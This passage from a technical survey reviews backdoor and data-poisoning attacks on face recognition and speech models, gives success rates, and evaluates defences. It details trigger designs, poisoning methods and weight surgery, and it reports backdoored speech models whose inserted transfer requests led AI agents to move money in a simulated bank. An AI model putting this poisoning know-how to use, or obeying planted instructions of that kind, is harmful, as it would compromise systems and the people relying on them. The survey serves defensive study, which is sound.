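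All four triggers were drawn onto existing images. Strong blur and JPEG compression greatly reduced the success of the eyebrow trigger, while random noise reduced it less. A surveillance camera that compresses its video might therefore weaken the trigger even if the attacker reproduced it perfectly with cosmetics. *FIDA* notes that some people naturally resemble a trigger, and that this may vary with age, gender and culture, but does not measure how often they would set off the backdoor.

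Sun and colleagues' own trigger is a style of make-up. They trained a generator network to copy make-up from one photograph to another. For each poisoned training picture, the generator selected the most suitable of 16 reference styles, so that the pictures would be less alike and harder to detect. During the attack, it always used the style it had selected most often. The attack succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on PubFig and at least 99.7% of the time on VGGFace2, with little change in accuracy on ordinary pictures.

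Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack, in which the attacker only poisons data and queries the model. But their full method requires more access than an image supplier normally has. Halfway through training, they used the partly trained model's embeddings to improve the generator, then replaced all the poisoned pictures with new ones. Without this step, average success fell only from 96.0% to 95.4% on PubFig and from 99.8% to 99.7% on VGGFace2, so the attack would work almost as well for a supplier who delivers the pictures once.

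Reproducing the trigger at a door is a bigger problem. The tests used only edited images, and the generator can make changes that no cosmetic would produce. The improved generator makes subtler make-up, which helps it pass human inspection but probably makes it harder to copy by hand. Real make-up would look ordinary to a guard, but it is unknown how many innocent people would set off the backdoor with their own.

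### Identity as the trigger, in faces and in voices

The attacker has the least to do when the trigger is a person's identity, as in weight surgery, where natural photographs of the chosen person are enough. A study of speech recognition suggests that identity can also work as a trigger in models that, unlike face recognition models, are not built to represent it.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted backdoors in speech-to-text models. The altered models wrote "I am hacked" whenever one chosen person spoke, and transcribed other people more or less as before.

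The attacker retrains the model in two phases. The first teaches it to distinguish 251 speakers while it continues to learn transcription:

total loss = transcription loss + 0.3 × speaker identification loss

In the second phase, the attacker trains the model on recordings of the target labelled with the chosen phrase, mixed with correctly labelled recordings of other people. Two minutes of real speech were enough when combined with 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. The researchers tested the backdoor on real recordings from sessions not used in training.

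With the actor Judi Dench as the target, the backdoor worked on 90% of recordings in OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97% in NVIDIA's Parakeet. For four other actors, the averages in Whisper-medium were between 50% and 68%. Results also varied between training runs. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* notes that a single attempt could therefore fall far short of the average for Dench.

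These models retain information about the speaker even though transcription doesn't need it. In a model that had skipped the first phase, a simple linear classifier could identify the target from internal activity with about 98% accuracy. For the fixed phrase, skipping that phase hardly changed the success rate, but it made the backdoor less precise, raising false activations from 0% to 2.5% in one comparison. A face extractor's main task is already to separate people, so an attacker who targets one can start with the second phase.

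The study also measured accidental activation in more detail than most work on faces. In Whisper-medium, the Dench backdoor responded to fewer than 2% of recordings of other people in the main test. The backdoor for Naomi Watts responded to 10.9% of recordings from the 16 speakers whose voices most resembled hers, and 10 of those speakers set it off at least once. Similarity did not fully predict which speakers would set off a backdoor. With a larger Whisper model and Dench as the target, two people caused all 22 false activations among speakers with the same accent. A face backdoor could have the same weakness, with a low average rate of false activation but most cases caused by a few look-alikes.

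Background noise and echo reduced the success rate for Dench from 90% to between 81% and 84%. Limiting the sound to the frequency range of a telephone line reduced it to 53%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points over three training runs. Some of the backdoors evidently relied on parts of the voice outside that range. The equivalent for a face would be an image too blurred or badly lit to show what makes the person recognisable.

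The target in the speech study is usually a victim who knows nothing about the backdoor. In another test, the altered Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93% of Dench's transcripts. AI agents that read the altered transcripts made the transfer in a simulated bank 48% to 82% of the time. An identity backdoor in a face recognition system could likewise harm someone who never cooperates, for example by keeping a door locked for one employee.

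The comparison is limited because Krčo and colleagues retrained their models, whereas weight surgery edits one layer directly. Retraining Whisper-medium again on clean speech almost completely removed the backdoor, even without recordings of the target. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that handles both sound and text, kept much of its backdoor after some of the same treatments. Neither result shows how long an identity backdoor would last in a face extractor.

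### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | What the attacker needs at the moment of use | What people could notice | Accidental activation | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or wave in the file | Control of the upload or of the connection behind the camera | Nothing at the door; a patch is visible in stored pictures | Unlikely, because the pattern is artificial | None for the edit itself; a printed copy is less reliable |
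| Coloured light | A special lamp near the camera, at enrolment and again later | A lamp; stripes in stored pictures | Possible under flickering lights | One to four of ten pairs |
| Place | A picture taken in the chosen place | Nothing unusual | Anyone photographed there | Edited images only |
| Expression | The attacker's own face | An ordinary expression | Anyone who makes the same expression | Real photographs, but no live test |
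| Facial feature or make-up | Cosmetics or a change of facial hair, or an edited upload | Little | Plausible, but not measured | Tests on edited images |
| Identity | Only the chosen person's presence | Nothing | Look-alikes | Real photographs, but no live camera |

Triggers that require less control over the image tend to be more common in daily life, so accidental activation is more likely. A particular white square in the corner of a photograph is rarely there by chance, but an attacker at a door can't easily add one. Anyone can smile, so a smile is easy to use as a trigger but hard to keep secret. A one-to-one backdoor reduces this problem, but the attacker has to choose the impostor before training and obtain photographs of them.

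Using a person's identity as the trigger combines low control with a low risk of accidental activation, since few people look enough like the target. However, the attacker can't lend the trigger to an accomplice.

Among triggers that anyone can use, accessories still have the strongest physical evidence. The sunglasses that Wenger and colleagues' volunteers wore nearly always worked, while the lamp never worked for more than four pairs in ten. A guard may find it harder to object to the filters, places and make-up, but the evidence for them so far comes from edited photographs.

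## Whether one backdoored model defeats a whole system

Nearly all the success rates so far are for a single network that received its images directly. In a complete system, the detector has to find the face and the antispoofer has to accept it before the extractor can compare it with other faces. Either step can stop an attack that works perfectly on one network alone. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeed after passing through all these steps.

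The researchers combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 systems and tried 15 attacks, with at most one backdoored network in each system. They used 2,048 pictures of live faces and 2,048 of fakes, showing 256 people. They edited the trigger into these pictures and compared more than 250,000 pairs of different people who both carried it. In each pair, one person represents an accomplice who has enrolled with the trigger, and the other represents an attacker who shows it later.

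### The survival rate

For each attack, the researchers multiplied three shares:

survival rate = faces detected × faces passed as live × pairs matched

The first is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, which is roughly the share it finds. The second is the share of triggered faces the antispoofer passes as live. The third is the share of pairs the extractor matches.

Take a system with a MobileNetV1 detector, an antispoofer called AENet and a MobileFaceNet extractor that someone has poisoned to respond to a small patch. The detector finds 99.0% of the patched faces, AENet passes 20.5% and the extractor matches 97.8% of the pairs:

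0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198, or about 19.8%

The extractor makes the intended error almost every time it receives patched faces, but AENet stops four out of five of them.

The formula includes the detection and antispoofing shares only once, although two people have to show the trigger. That suits a system where the accomplice enrols by uploading a picture, or can keep trying until the system accepts one. If the enrolment picture had to pass the same checks at the first attempt, both shares would be squared and the overall rate would fall to 0.990² × 0.205² × 0.978, or 4.0%.

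### Detectors that invent or misplace faces

An attacker can corrupt a face detector in two ways. In a face generation attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a trigger. In a landmark shift attack, it finds the real face but misplaces the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) presents landmark shift as the first backdoor attack on the part of a detector that predicts the coordinates of these features.

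Both attacks use ordinary data poisoning. To make the detector invent faces, the attacker pastes a trigger, a small square of coloured noise or stripes, into training photographs and falsely annotates it as a face, with a box around the square and five evenly spaced landmarks inside. To make the detector misplace landmarks, the attacker puts the trigger on real faces and rotates the recorded landmarks by 30 degrees. (The formula in the study's appendix uses 0.3, which would be about 17 degrees if it is in radians.) The poisoning rate was 10% for patches and 5% for stripes.

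In isolation, the best versions of both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the detectors still found ordinary faces as well as before.

The system crops the square as if it were a face, and if the antispoofer passes it, the extractor computes its embedding. Two people who hold up the same square match, whatever their faces look like, because the extractor is comparing two pictures of the square. On average, unmodified extractors matched 95% of such pairs when the square contained noise and 99% when it contained stripes.

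Misplaced landmarks disrupt the alignment step, which uses them to rotate and scale the face. With a patch as the trigger, the landmarks moved by an average of 146 pixels in a picture 640 pixels wide, compared with 13 pixels without the trigger. A shift that large probably leaves the picture crooked, with grey padding in place of part of the face. The extractor's training didn't include such pictures, so it may give many of them similar embeddings. Whatever the cause, different people often matched, which surprised the researchers.

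### Antispoofers that pass fakes as live

To poison an antispoofer, Le Roux and colleagues added a trigger to pictures of fake faces and changed their labels to "live", at a poisoning rate of 10%. When tested alone, the poisoned antispoofers accepted almost every fake with the trigger. The table shows the results for complete systems, averaged over all 20. The researchers optimised the computed pattern to excite a chosen neuron, as in the Trojaning attack.

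| Trigger | Fakes passed without the trigger | Fakes passed with the trigger | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 12.4% | 94.1% | 61.0% |
| Glasses | 26.7% | 77.4% | 36.5% |
| Patch | 16.3% | 57.2% | 2.4% |
| Computed pattern | 12.4% | 14.5% | 0.7% |

The computed pattern almost stopped working. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that the alignment step destroys its fine detail. These antispoofers were also fairly weak, since they accepted between an eighth and a quarter of fakes that carried no trigger.

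The patch's survival rate of 2.4% makes that backdoor look harmless because the formula counts only matches between different people. A small patch on each face should not make an unmodified extractor match two strangers. An attacker with a backdoored antispoofer would more likely hold up a photograph of an employee with the patch on it, which requires no accomplice. The antispoofer would pass the photograph more than half the time, and the extractor would then compare it with the employee's stored embedding. Le Roux and colleagues do not report how often this attack would succeed.

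Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, designed a poisoning attack against antispoofers, which check whether a face is live. The attacker picks one fake, such as a particular person's face on a phone screen. A neural network then hides the facial features of that picture in photographs of live people, with only slight visible changes around the eyes and mouth. The altered photographs still show live people, so their labels stay correct. An antispoofer trained on them should pass the chosen fake as live and still reject others.

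The results varied a lot between antispoofers and datasets. On SiW, a collection of videos of 165 people, an antispoofer called STDN passed the chosen fake every time when half the data was poisoned, but its average error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which an owner might notice. PatchNet, another antispoofer, passed the fake every time at a poisoning rate of 60%, and its ordinary error rate fell slightly. On a second collection, OULU-NPU, even a poisoning rate of 80% gave a success rate of only 43%.

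Few image suppliers control that much of a customer's data, so the attack is more plausible for someone who runs the training or supplies the whole dataset. The experiments also stopped at the antispoofer and did not test the extractor. If the attack works in a complete system, the extractor should match the picture on the screen to the person it shows, as it would any clear photograph.

### Why the extractor is not always the best target

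The next table compares two systems that differ only in their antispoofer. Both have a ResNet50 detector and a MobileFaceNet extractor. The extractor attacks use changed labels.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Survival rate with AENet | Survival rate with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Patch | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Extractor | Stripes | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 51.5% | 40.8% |
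| Antispoofer | Stripes | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| Detector (invented face) | Patch | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Detector (invented face) | Stripes | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| Detector (misplaced landmarks) | Patch | 27.8% | 0.8% |
| Detector (misplaced landmarks) | Stripes | 90.6% | 1.4% |

The extractor comes last, so a backdoor there does not help the trigger get past the antispoofer. A backdoor in the antispoofer lets the trigger through. A backdoor in the detector changes the image that both later networks receive, which can be enough to mislead them even though they are unaltered.

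The misplaced-landmark attack was even more effective in the system from the worked example, which uses a MobileNetV1 detector. With stripes as the trigger, the detector found 97.4% of the faces, AENet passed 97.6% and the extractor matched about 98% of the pairs. The survival rate was 93.4%, compared with 19.8% for the patch attack on the extractor.

Replacing AENet with MobileNetV2 reduced that 93.4% to 0.9%. MobileNetV2 passed only 1.6% of the crooked faces. Neither antispoofer had learned to handle such pictures, so which way each one errs may be largely luck. An attacker who poisons a detector without knowing which antispoofer the customer uses therefore risks failure. The patch attack on the extractor is weaker, but its survival rate hardly depends on the antispoofer.

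The comparison also mixes two kinds of trigger. Le Roux and colleagues found that a striped trigger on the detector was the best attack in 16 of the 20 systems, but they consider stripes across a whole face hard to produce in real life. Among the patch-like triggers, which someone could print or wear, the glasses trigger on the antispoofer had the highest average survival rate, at 36.5%. The invented face averaged 19.4% and the poisoned extractor 19.7%.

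Poisoning the extractor worked little better than FIBA, which had an average survival rate of 24.3% with no backdoor in any network. FIBA only requires an accomplice to enrol while wearing a printed pattern. The poisoned extractor's advantage is that its patch is much smaller than a FIBA mask.

All these figures assume an accomplice. Master face attacks on the extractor are meant to work without an accomplice, but they survived less than 10% of the time, excluding the worst extractors.

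### What the systems do without a backdoor

The study's latest tables list a false rejection rate of 96.0% for the unmodified AENet on clean faces. If this figure is correct, the system would reject 96 of every 100 honest users, and the survival rates would apply to a system too unreliable for practical use.

The label is almost certainly wrong, and the figure is the share of live faces that AENet accepts. An earlier version of the study prints the same column under the heading "AR", presumably for acceptance rate. AENet also classified 95.3% of pictures correctly in isolation, which is inconsistent with rejecting nearly every live face. The test pictures in the rows for backdoored antispoofers are all fakes, so a false rejection rate would make no sense.

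The correction doesn't change the survival rates, because the formula uses only the figures for triggered faces, but it does change how to interpret them. AENet accepts 96.0% of ordinary live faces but only 20.5% of live faces with a patch, so the patch does make it classify live faces as fake. It accepts 97.6% of the crooked striped faces, slightly more than the share of ordinary ones.

The extractor's clean column also has conflicting labels. The latest tables call it a false rejection rate, while the earlier version calls it a false match rate. The column must show how often two different people match without any trigger, because one poisoned GhostFaceNet extractor scored 99.6% in it and a note explains that this extractor matched everyone with everyone. The researchers suspect that grey padding from the alignment step triggered its backdoor on every face.

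Read this way, the extractors were lenient. In the systems with unmodified networks, this rate was about 0.7% for IR-SE-50, 4% for MobileFaceNet and 14% for RobFaceNet. An operator who tolerates one false acceptance per thousand comparisons would need a stricter threshold, which might lower some survival rates considerably. But leniency alone does not explain the result for misplaced landmarks. With IR-SE-50, the strictest of the five extractors, the survival rate was still 92.3% in a system with the same detector and antispoofer as in the worked example.

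A more serious gap is that the tables give no survival rate for a trigger in a system without any backdoor. The rows for backdoored antispoofers allow an estimate, because the extractor in those rows is unmodified. In the system with a ResNet50 detector, AENet and MobileFaceNet, the detector found 98.4% of striped faces and the unmodified AENet passed 81.4%. The unmodified extractor matched 88.8% of striped pairs, although that figure comes from pictures of fakes. The estimate is then

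0.984 × 0.814 × 0.888 = 0.711, or about 71%

Poisoning the extractor raised this only to 77.1%. Most of that attack's apparent success therefore comes from the stripes, which make even a clean extractor produce similar features for different faces.

The same calculation for IR-SE-50 gives 17% without a backdoor, 39.1% with a poisoned extractor and 90.1% with a detector that misplaces landmarks. For a patch on MobileFaceNet, the estimate is about 0.5% without a backdoor and the rate after poisoning is 18.3%. The results for patches and misplaced landmarks are therefore much better evidence of what a backdoor can do than the results for striped attacks on the extractor.

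Real systems may also contain networks that the study left out. In a preliminary test, Le Roux and colleagues added a network that checks image quality to the system from the worked example. They reported a survival rate of 51.3% for the patch on the extractor, compared with 19.8% without the check. An additional check can only remove faces, so something else must have changed between the two tests, and the higher figure is weak evidence about the effect of quality checks.

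### Printed triggers and a sticky note

The researchers also printed some of the triggers and held them in front of a webcam. The printed square reliably made the detector report a false face. The landmark attack was less reliable because the detector's output flickered between the correct and the shifted positions. The researchers give no success rates for these two tests, so it is unclear how much of the 93.4% would remain outside edited pictures.

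Le Roux and colleagues reported figures for the sticky-note attack described earlier. They varied the appearance of the pasted note during training so that the extractor, a MobileFaceNet, would learn to recognise a real one. They then built a complete system with a MobileNetV1 detector and AENet, and photographed ten recruits in nine sessions over two days.

The survival rate was up to 70% over a little over 50 pairs of different people photographed on the same day. It dropped to about 20% when the two pictures came from different days, which the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. An accomplice would normally enrol days or weeks before the attacker arrives, so the lower figure is more realistic. A 20% rate would still be a serious weakness at an unattended door that allows repeated attempts.

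The sample is small. Ten people can form only 45 different pairs, so the 50 comparisons must have repeated some pairs. Even if the comparisons had been independent, the same-day rate could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 56% to 81%, and the rate across days from 11% to 33%. These ranges do not overlap, so the drop is probably real, but two days are too few to show how the rate would vary over a longer period.

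The backdoor also stopped working in some cases when a hand covered two or more of the note's edges, when someone crossed out the note with a pen, or when squeezing it made the lighting on its surface uneven. Small dots on the note did not stop the backdoor, and neither did red writing, probably because one of the 20 training photographs showed a note with the word "test" on it.

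## Which defences answer which attacks

The checks a defender can run depend on what they have access to. A company that trains its own extractor can examine every training picture. A customer who downloads a model has its weights but usually not the training data, and a customer of an online face recognition service has only the pictures they send and the answers they receive. Most published defences also assume that the attack uses a trigger, or that the model chooses from a fixed list of people, so they cannot work against every attack.

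### Removing suspicious people from the training data

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that when they trained extractors from scratch, faces with an all-to-one trigger usually began to match each other before the model had learned to recognise ordinary people. Their defence, early identity pruning, relies on this difference in timing. The defender has to control the training, but needs neither a clean dataset nor knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

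During training, the network guesses a name for each picture. The defence counts how many pictures of each person the network has seen and how many it has named correctly. After 500 batches, it computes

accuracy for a person = correct guesses / pictures seen

and removes the person with the highest accuracy from the training data. It then resets the counts and repeats this every 500 batches until it has removed ten people. (The printed pseudocode picks the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the paper's explanation and is presumably a misprint.)

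The attack success rate fell to zero within 3,000 batches on all five extractor designs, so the poisoned identity was probably among the first six removed. The other nine identities removed from each dataset were clean, but this was a small loss among 85,000, and the protected models performed about as well as normally trained ones. An open-set extractor can also still recognise people removed from its training data.

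The result may partly reflect how often the target's name appeared. At the 5% poisoning rate of the main experiments, about 51 pictures in every batch carry that name, while an average person appears about six times in 500 batches. A network might learn such a common name early even without a trigger, and counting the pictures under each name would expose it. A harder test would be the lowest rate at which the attack still worked, one poisoned picture every two batches, but the description of the pruning experiment doesn't mention a rate that low. *BackdoorBench* also found exceptions to the head start.

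Le Roux and colleagues recommend limiting the number of pictures per person, a defence that requires only the training data. With a limit of 500, an attacker who needs 2,900 poisoned pictures would have to spread them over six names, and pruning could still remove all six. With a limit of 200, the attacker would need 15 names, but pruning removes only ten. A trainer who sets a stricter limit should therefore also prune more people.

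Neither precaution suits an attack that has no target name, such as the master face attack with shuffled names, which still works for an attacker with an enrolled accomplice. If 290,000 poisoned pictures are spread evenly over 85,000 names, each person has only three or four, too few for any reasonable limit to exclude. There would also be no single person to prune. Checking the labels might work, because about one picture in 20 would have the wrong name.

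### Looking for individual poisoned pictures

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are older methods meant to find the poisoned pictures in the training data. Both record how the trained network's inner neurons respond to each training picture, so the defender needs access to both the data and the neurons. Activation Clustering then looks for separate groups of responses, while Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers.

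Wenger and colleagues tested both defences on their classifiers, using real objects other than earrings as triggers. Spectral Signatures found between 41% and 45% of the poisoned pictures, depending on the object. When the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%.

The share of poisoned pictures left after removal helps explain this. In these tests, 25 of every 100 pictures were poisoned. If the defender removes ten of the poisoned ones, 15 of the remaining 90 pictures, or 17%, are still poisoned, which is within the 15% to 25% that Wenger and colleagues found sufficient for the attack.

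Activation Clustering detected 41% to 54% of the poisoned pictures, but with a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. If that rate is the share of clean pictures it flagged, the method did worse than random guessing. Wenger and colleagues found that the network's neurons responded similarly to pictures with and without the objects, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They think this is because real objects resemble what the network learned from clean pictures more closely than artificial patterns do.

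### Inspecting the weights

Weight surgery uses no poisoned pictures, but it can leave a trace in the edited layer's weight matrix. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Zehavi and colleagues explain that a trained layer normally has full rank, because the randomness of training makes it very unlikely that one row is an exact combination of the others. Weight surgery removes a direction from every embedding, so the rank falls by one.

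Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, with the rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Removing the direction (1, 1) from its outputs changes the rows to (½, −½, ½) and (−½, ½, −½). The second row is now −1 times the first, so the rank has fallen from 2 to 1. This is easy to miss because none of the entries is zero.

A customer can run this test with only the weights, without photographs or a clean copy of the model. This is usually done by computing the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. A value of zero means that a direction is missing. Shattering ten people would reduce the rank of a 512-dimensional layer to 502. In experiments by Zehavi and colleagues, the attack barely affected the distribution of the nonzero values.

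Zehavi and colleagues also found a variant of the attack that passes this test, so full rank does not prove that a model is clean. Low rank does not prove an attack either, because some developers lower a layer's rank to make a model smaller.

Unnervik's thesis proposes a broader comparison for models whose publishers name the network design and a public training dataset. The defender repeats the training several times to produce a set of clean models, then checks whether the published model's weights are similar to those of the clean models. In a preliminary experiment, Unnervik retrained two face classifiers on poisoned pictures and found that the weights changed mostly in the layers near the output, so the comparison can concentrate on those layers.

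In FaceNet, the layer that produces the embedding is a matrix of 512 by 1,792 weights. The method splits it into 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers, or the other way round, and ignores their order, because two training runs may learn similar vectors in different positions. It compresses the vectors while keeping about 95% of their variation, then fits a statistical model G, a mixture of bell curves, to the vectors of the clean networks. The score of a suspect network with vectors x₁ to xₙ is

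P(x₁ | G) × P(x₂ | G) × … × P(xₙ | G)

The product is low if many of the vectors would be unusual in a clean network, and a product below a chosen threshold counts as evidence of a backdoor. Multiplying the probabilities relies on the simplifying assumption that the vectors are independent.

Unnervik tested the method on 30 clean FaceNets and 22 with one-to-one backdoors, using various triggers, positions and pairs of people. A plot of the weights showed several places where the vectors of the backdoored networks had moved away from those of the clean ones. The test was favourable to the method because Unnervik had retrained only the last layers of all these networks, so the backdoors had to be in the part that the method examined.

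This defence needs the weights, the training data and enough computing power to train dozens of models. It also needs the public dataset to be clean. If an image supplier has poisoned that dataset, every retrained model will contain the same backdoor, and the suspect model will look normal by comparison. The defence is therefore better suited to catching a dishonest trainer or publisher.

### Searching for a trigger

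Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean pictures. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target's name, so making the model output that name should take a smaller change to the picture than making it output any other.

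For each name the classifier can give, an optimisation program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that name to pictures of other people. The method then checks whether the smallest of these patterns is an outlier:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

Suppose a classifier knows seven people, and the patterns have sizes 20, 60, 80, 90, 100, 110 and 130. The median is 90. The distances from it are 70, 30, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 40, and their median is 20. The index for the smallest pattern is 70 / (1.4826 × 20), or 2.4, and anything above 2 counts as a backdoor. If the trigger were a larger object and the smallest pattern had size 45, the index would be 1.5 and the model would pass.

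Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in 60% of models with dot stickers as the trigger, 30% with white tape and 10% with sunglasses. It detected none of the backdoors triggered by a bandana or a tattoo. Trigger size alone cannot explain these differences, since the tattoos were small.

The method can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023), a paper on data poisoning, shows that the search can find a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. In one example, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the classifier's response to it was correct. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch. *Pick your Poison* proposes repairing a copy of the model first and using that copy to guide the search.

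Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger exists, that it works on most faces, and that the model has a list of possible answers. Weight surgery violates the first assumption because the chosen person's face is enough to activate the backdoor, so there is no pattern to reconstruct. One-to-one attacks violate the second. A search for them would have to consider each pair of impostor and victim separately, as Unnervik and colleagues point out for a related method. For the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, that is about 112 million pairs.

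An open-set extractor has no fixed list of output identities, so a defender cannot search for a trigger for each one. The defender could instead search for a pattern that makes different people match each other. But FIBA, the enrolment attack with a printed mask, found such patterns for unaltered extractors, so finding one would be weak evidence of a backdoor unless the pattern was unusually small.

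An antispoofer does have a list of possible answers, but it contains only "live" and "fake", so the outlier calculation cannot single out either one. Two numbers are always equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patterns is.

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* tested Neural Cleanse and a form of pruning against its coloured stripes, but only on the classifier version of the attack, because both defences require a list of possible target names. The pruning removes neurons with unusually high activity, on the assumption that the trigger causes it. Stronger pruning reduced the attack's success but made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary people. Wenger and colleagues did not test *Fine-Pruning*'s defence, because it requires retraining on a trusted set of clean pictures.

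### Identifying a worn trigger

Raj and colleagues try to name the accessory that triggers a backdoor. The defender needs the weights, about 200 clean pictures and a catalogue of things people might wear. As in Neural Cleanse, the search begins by computing a pattern v that makes the model give a chosen name t:

minimise: average loss(picture + v, t) + λ₁ · roughness(v) + λ₂ · size(v)

The roughness term favours patterns with few edges, which look more like solid objects. A program then compares the pattern with each accessory in the catalogue and finds the position and scale where they match best. It pastes the accessory onto clean pictures at that position and scale, and measures how often the model gives the name t. It then ranks the accessories by how often they work.

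The researchers used a catalogue of 50 accessories that were similar, but not identical, to the attackers' triggers. The table shows how often the top five candidates included an accessory of the right type and colour, such as a red hat. The brute-force method pastes every object at many positions and scales without computing a pattern first.

| Test | Brute force | Search without the roughness term | Full search |
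|---|---|---|---|
| One object, 50 candidates | 56% | 66% | 74% |
| One object, 151 candidates | 38% | 60% | 68% |
| Two objects together | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The larger catalogue includes 101 everyday objects from another dataset. For triggers made of two objects, the full search rarely found the right pair, though sometimes its only mistake was a slightly different colour. The pairs it returned still fooled the models 89% of the time on average.

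The method is less useful for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Raj and colleagues reported that, with an alarm threshold of 80%, it detected 94% of backdoored models but also flagged half of the clean ones. (They describe a test on ten models of each kind, which could not produce a rate of exactly 94%.) At those rates, if one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, an alarm would raise the probability that a particular model had one from 1% to only about 1.9%. The method is more useful when an investigator already has another reason to suspect a model.

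A customer with an open-set extractor would have to use the people enrolled in the system in place of a classifier's list of names, for example by testing whether wearing an accessory makes strangers match the same employee.

### Checking pictures as they arrive

Some defences check each new picture instead of the model. STRIP, for example, blends the picture with several random clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. An ordinary face becomes hard to recognise when blended, so the predictions vary. If a trigger is present and survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the target's identity. The defender needs some clean pictures and the model's predictions, but not its weights.

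STRIP did poorly against real objects used as triggers. When Wenger and colleagues set it to flag 5% of clean pictures, it caught 41% of the pictures with a sunglasses trigger and 11% of those with an outlined tattoo. STRIP blends each picture with others, which makes these objects faint, while the bright artificial patterns it was designed for stay visible.

TrueBiometric, by contrast, looks for triggers with five general-purpose models that can interpret images, rather than with the face recognition model (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025, *From Detection to Correction*). Each model checks the picture for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural make-up or glasses that look digitally added. If at least three models detect something, the system treats the picture as poisoned. The same check can screen training pictures and pictures taken at the door.

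The test used 100 pictures from each of two face datasets. On PubFig, the vote caught all ten poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged five of the 90 clean ones. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, it caught all 17 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged one of the 83 clean ones. One of the voting models, GPT-4.1, made no mistakes on either dataset, so it did slightly better alone than the vote did. The samples are small, so catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

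The poisoned pictures contained edited make-up or hidden computed patterns, and the question mentioned cosmetic overlays and pixel noise. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would flag real sunglasses, which look the same on an attacker as on anyone else. If the trigger is a person's identity, their face would contain nothing for the models to flag.

TrueBiometric also tries to repair the pictures it flags, by changing the pixels until a classifier gives the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this worked every time, but the procedure requires the correct name and a classifier trained only on clean data. An operator with such a classifier could use it for recognition in place of the backdoored one. At a door, the correct name is also what the system has to determine. If it used the name the visitor claimed, the repair would make an impostor look more like the victim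 to the classifier.

The repair's perfect score is weak evidence that it removes the trigger, because similar methods can alter a picture so that the model gives it almost any name. The repair also made large changes to the pictures. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most altered pixel in each picture changed by an average of 85 steps on the 255-step scale.

### Comparing two models

Unnervik and colleagues designed model pairing for open-set recognition. The system gives each picture to two extractors and raises an alarm if their embeddings disagree. The defender needs a second model and access to both models' embeddings, but not their weights.

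Two extractors arrange faces differently, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. Earlier research had found that a simple linear formula can roughly convert one face model's embeddings into another's:

translated embedding = W · embedding + c

Unnervik and colleagues learned the matrix W and the vector c from about 13,000 unlabelled face pictures in seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The alarm depends on the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the other model's embedding.

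Suppose embeddings have two numbers. Model A places Bruce Lee at (1, 0) and Rowan Atkinson at (0, 1), while model B places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The translation rotates B's embeddings by 90 degrees to match A's. Now suppose B has a backdoor that makes it give Lee Atkinson's embedding when a checkerboard appears on Lee's face. For that picture, A still gives (1, 0), but B gives (−1, 0), which translates to (0, 1). The similarity falls from 1 to 0, and the system raises an alarm.

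The researchers paired backdoored FaceNets with clean FaceNets, with other backdoored FaceNets and with InsightFace, a separately trained extractor. The table shows how many triggered pictures escaped detection at three alarm settings. Each range covers five kinds of pairing.

| Alarms on ordinary pictures | Checkerboard missed | Small square missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14–91% | 37–80% |
| 1% | 0.6–49% | 11–33% |
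| 5% | 0–13% | 4–7% |

Detection was good only when the system also raised a false alarm on one ordinary picture in 20, or about 50 unnecessary checks a day at a gate with 1,000 daily travellers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, pairs of one clean and one backdoored FaceNet missed at most 1.5% of the checkerboards, while pairs with InsightFace missed 37% to 49%. Models of the same design probably agree more closely on ordinary faces, which makes a disagreement easier to see. A customer who buys from two independent suppliers is more likely to get two different designs.

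Model pairing can work even when neither model is clean. Pairs of FaceNets with different backdoors missed only 2% to 4% of triggered pictures at the 5% setting. But an alarm does not show which model is at fault unless the operator trusts one of them. Le Roux and colleagues say that one model must be known to be clean, and they doubt that every operator can obtain such a model or has the resources to run two at once.

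Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to put the same backdoor into both models. This is true for an attacker who tampers with one finished model, but someone who poisons a popular dataset might backdoor both at once. If both models learn the same trigger and target, they will agree on the wrong answer. The operator should therefore check that the two models have different training data as well as different suppliers.

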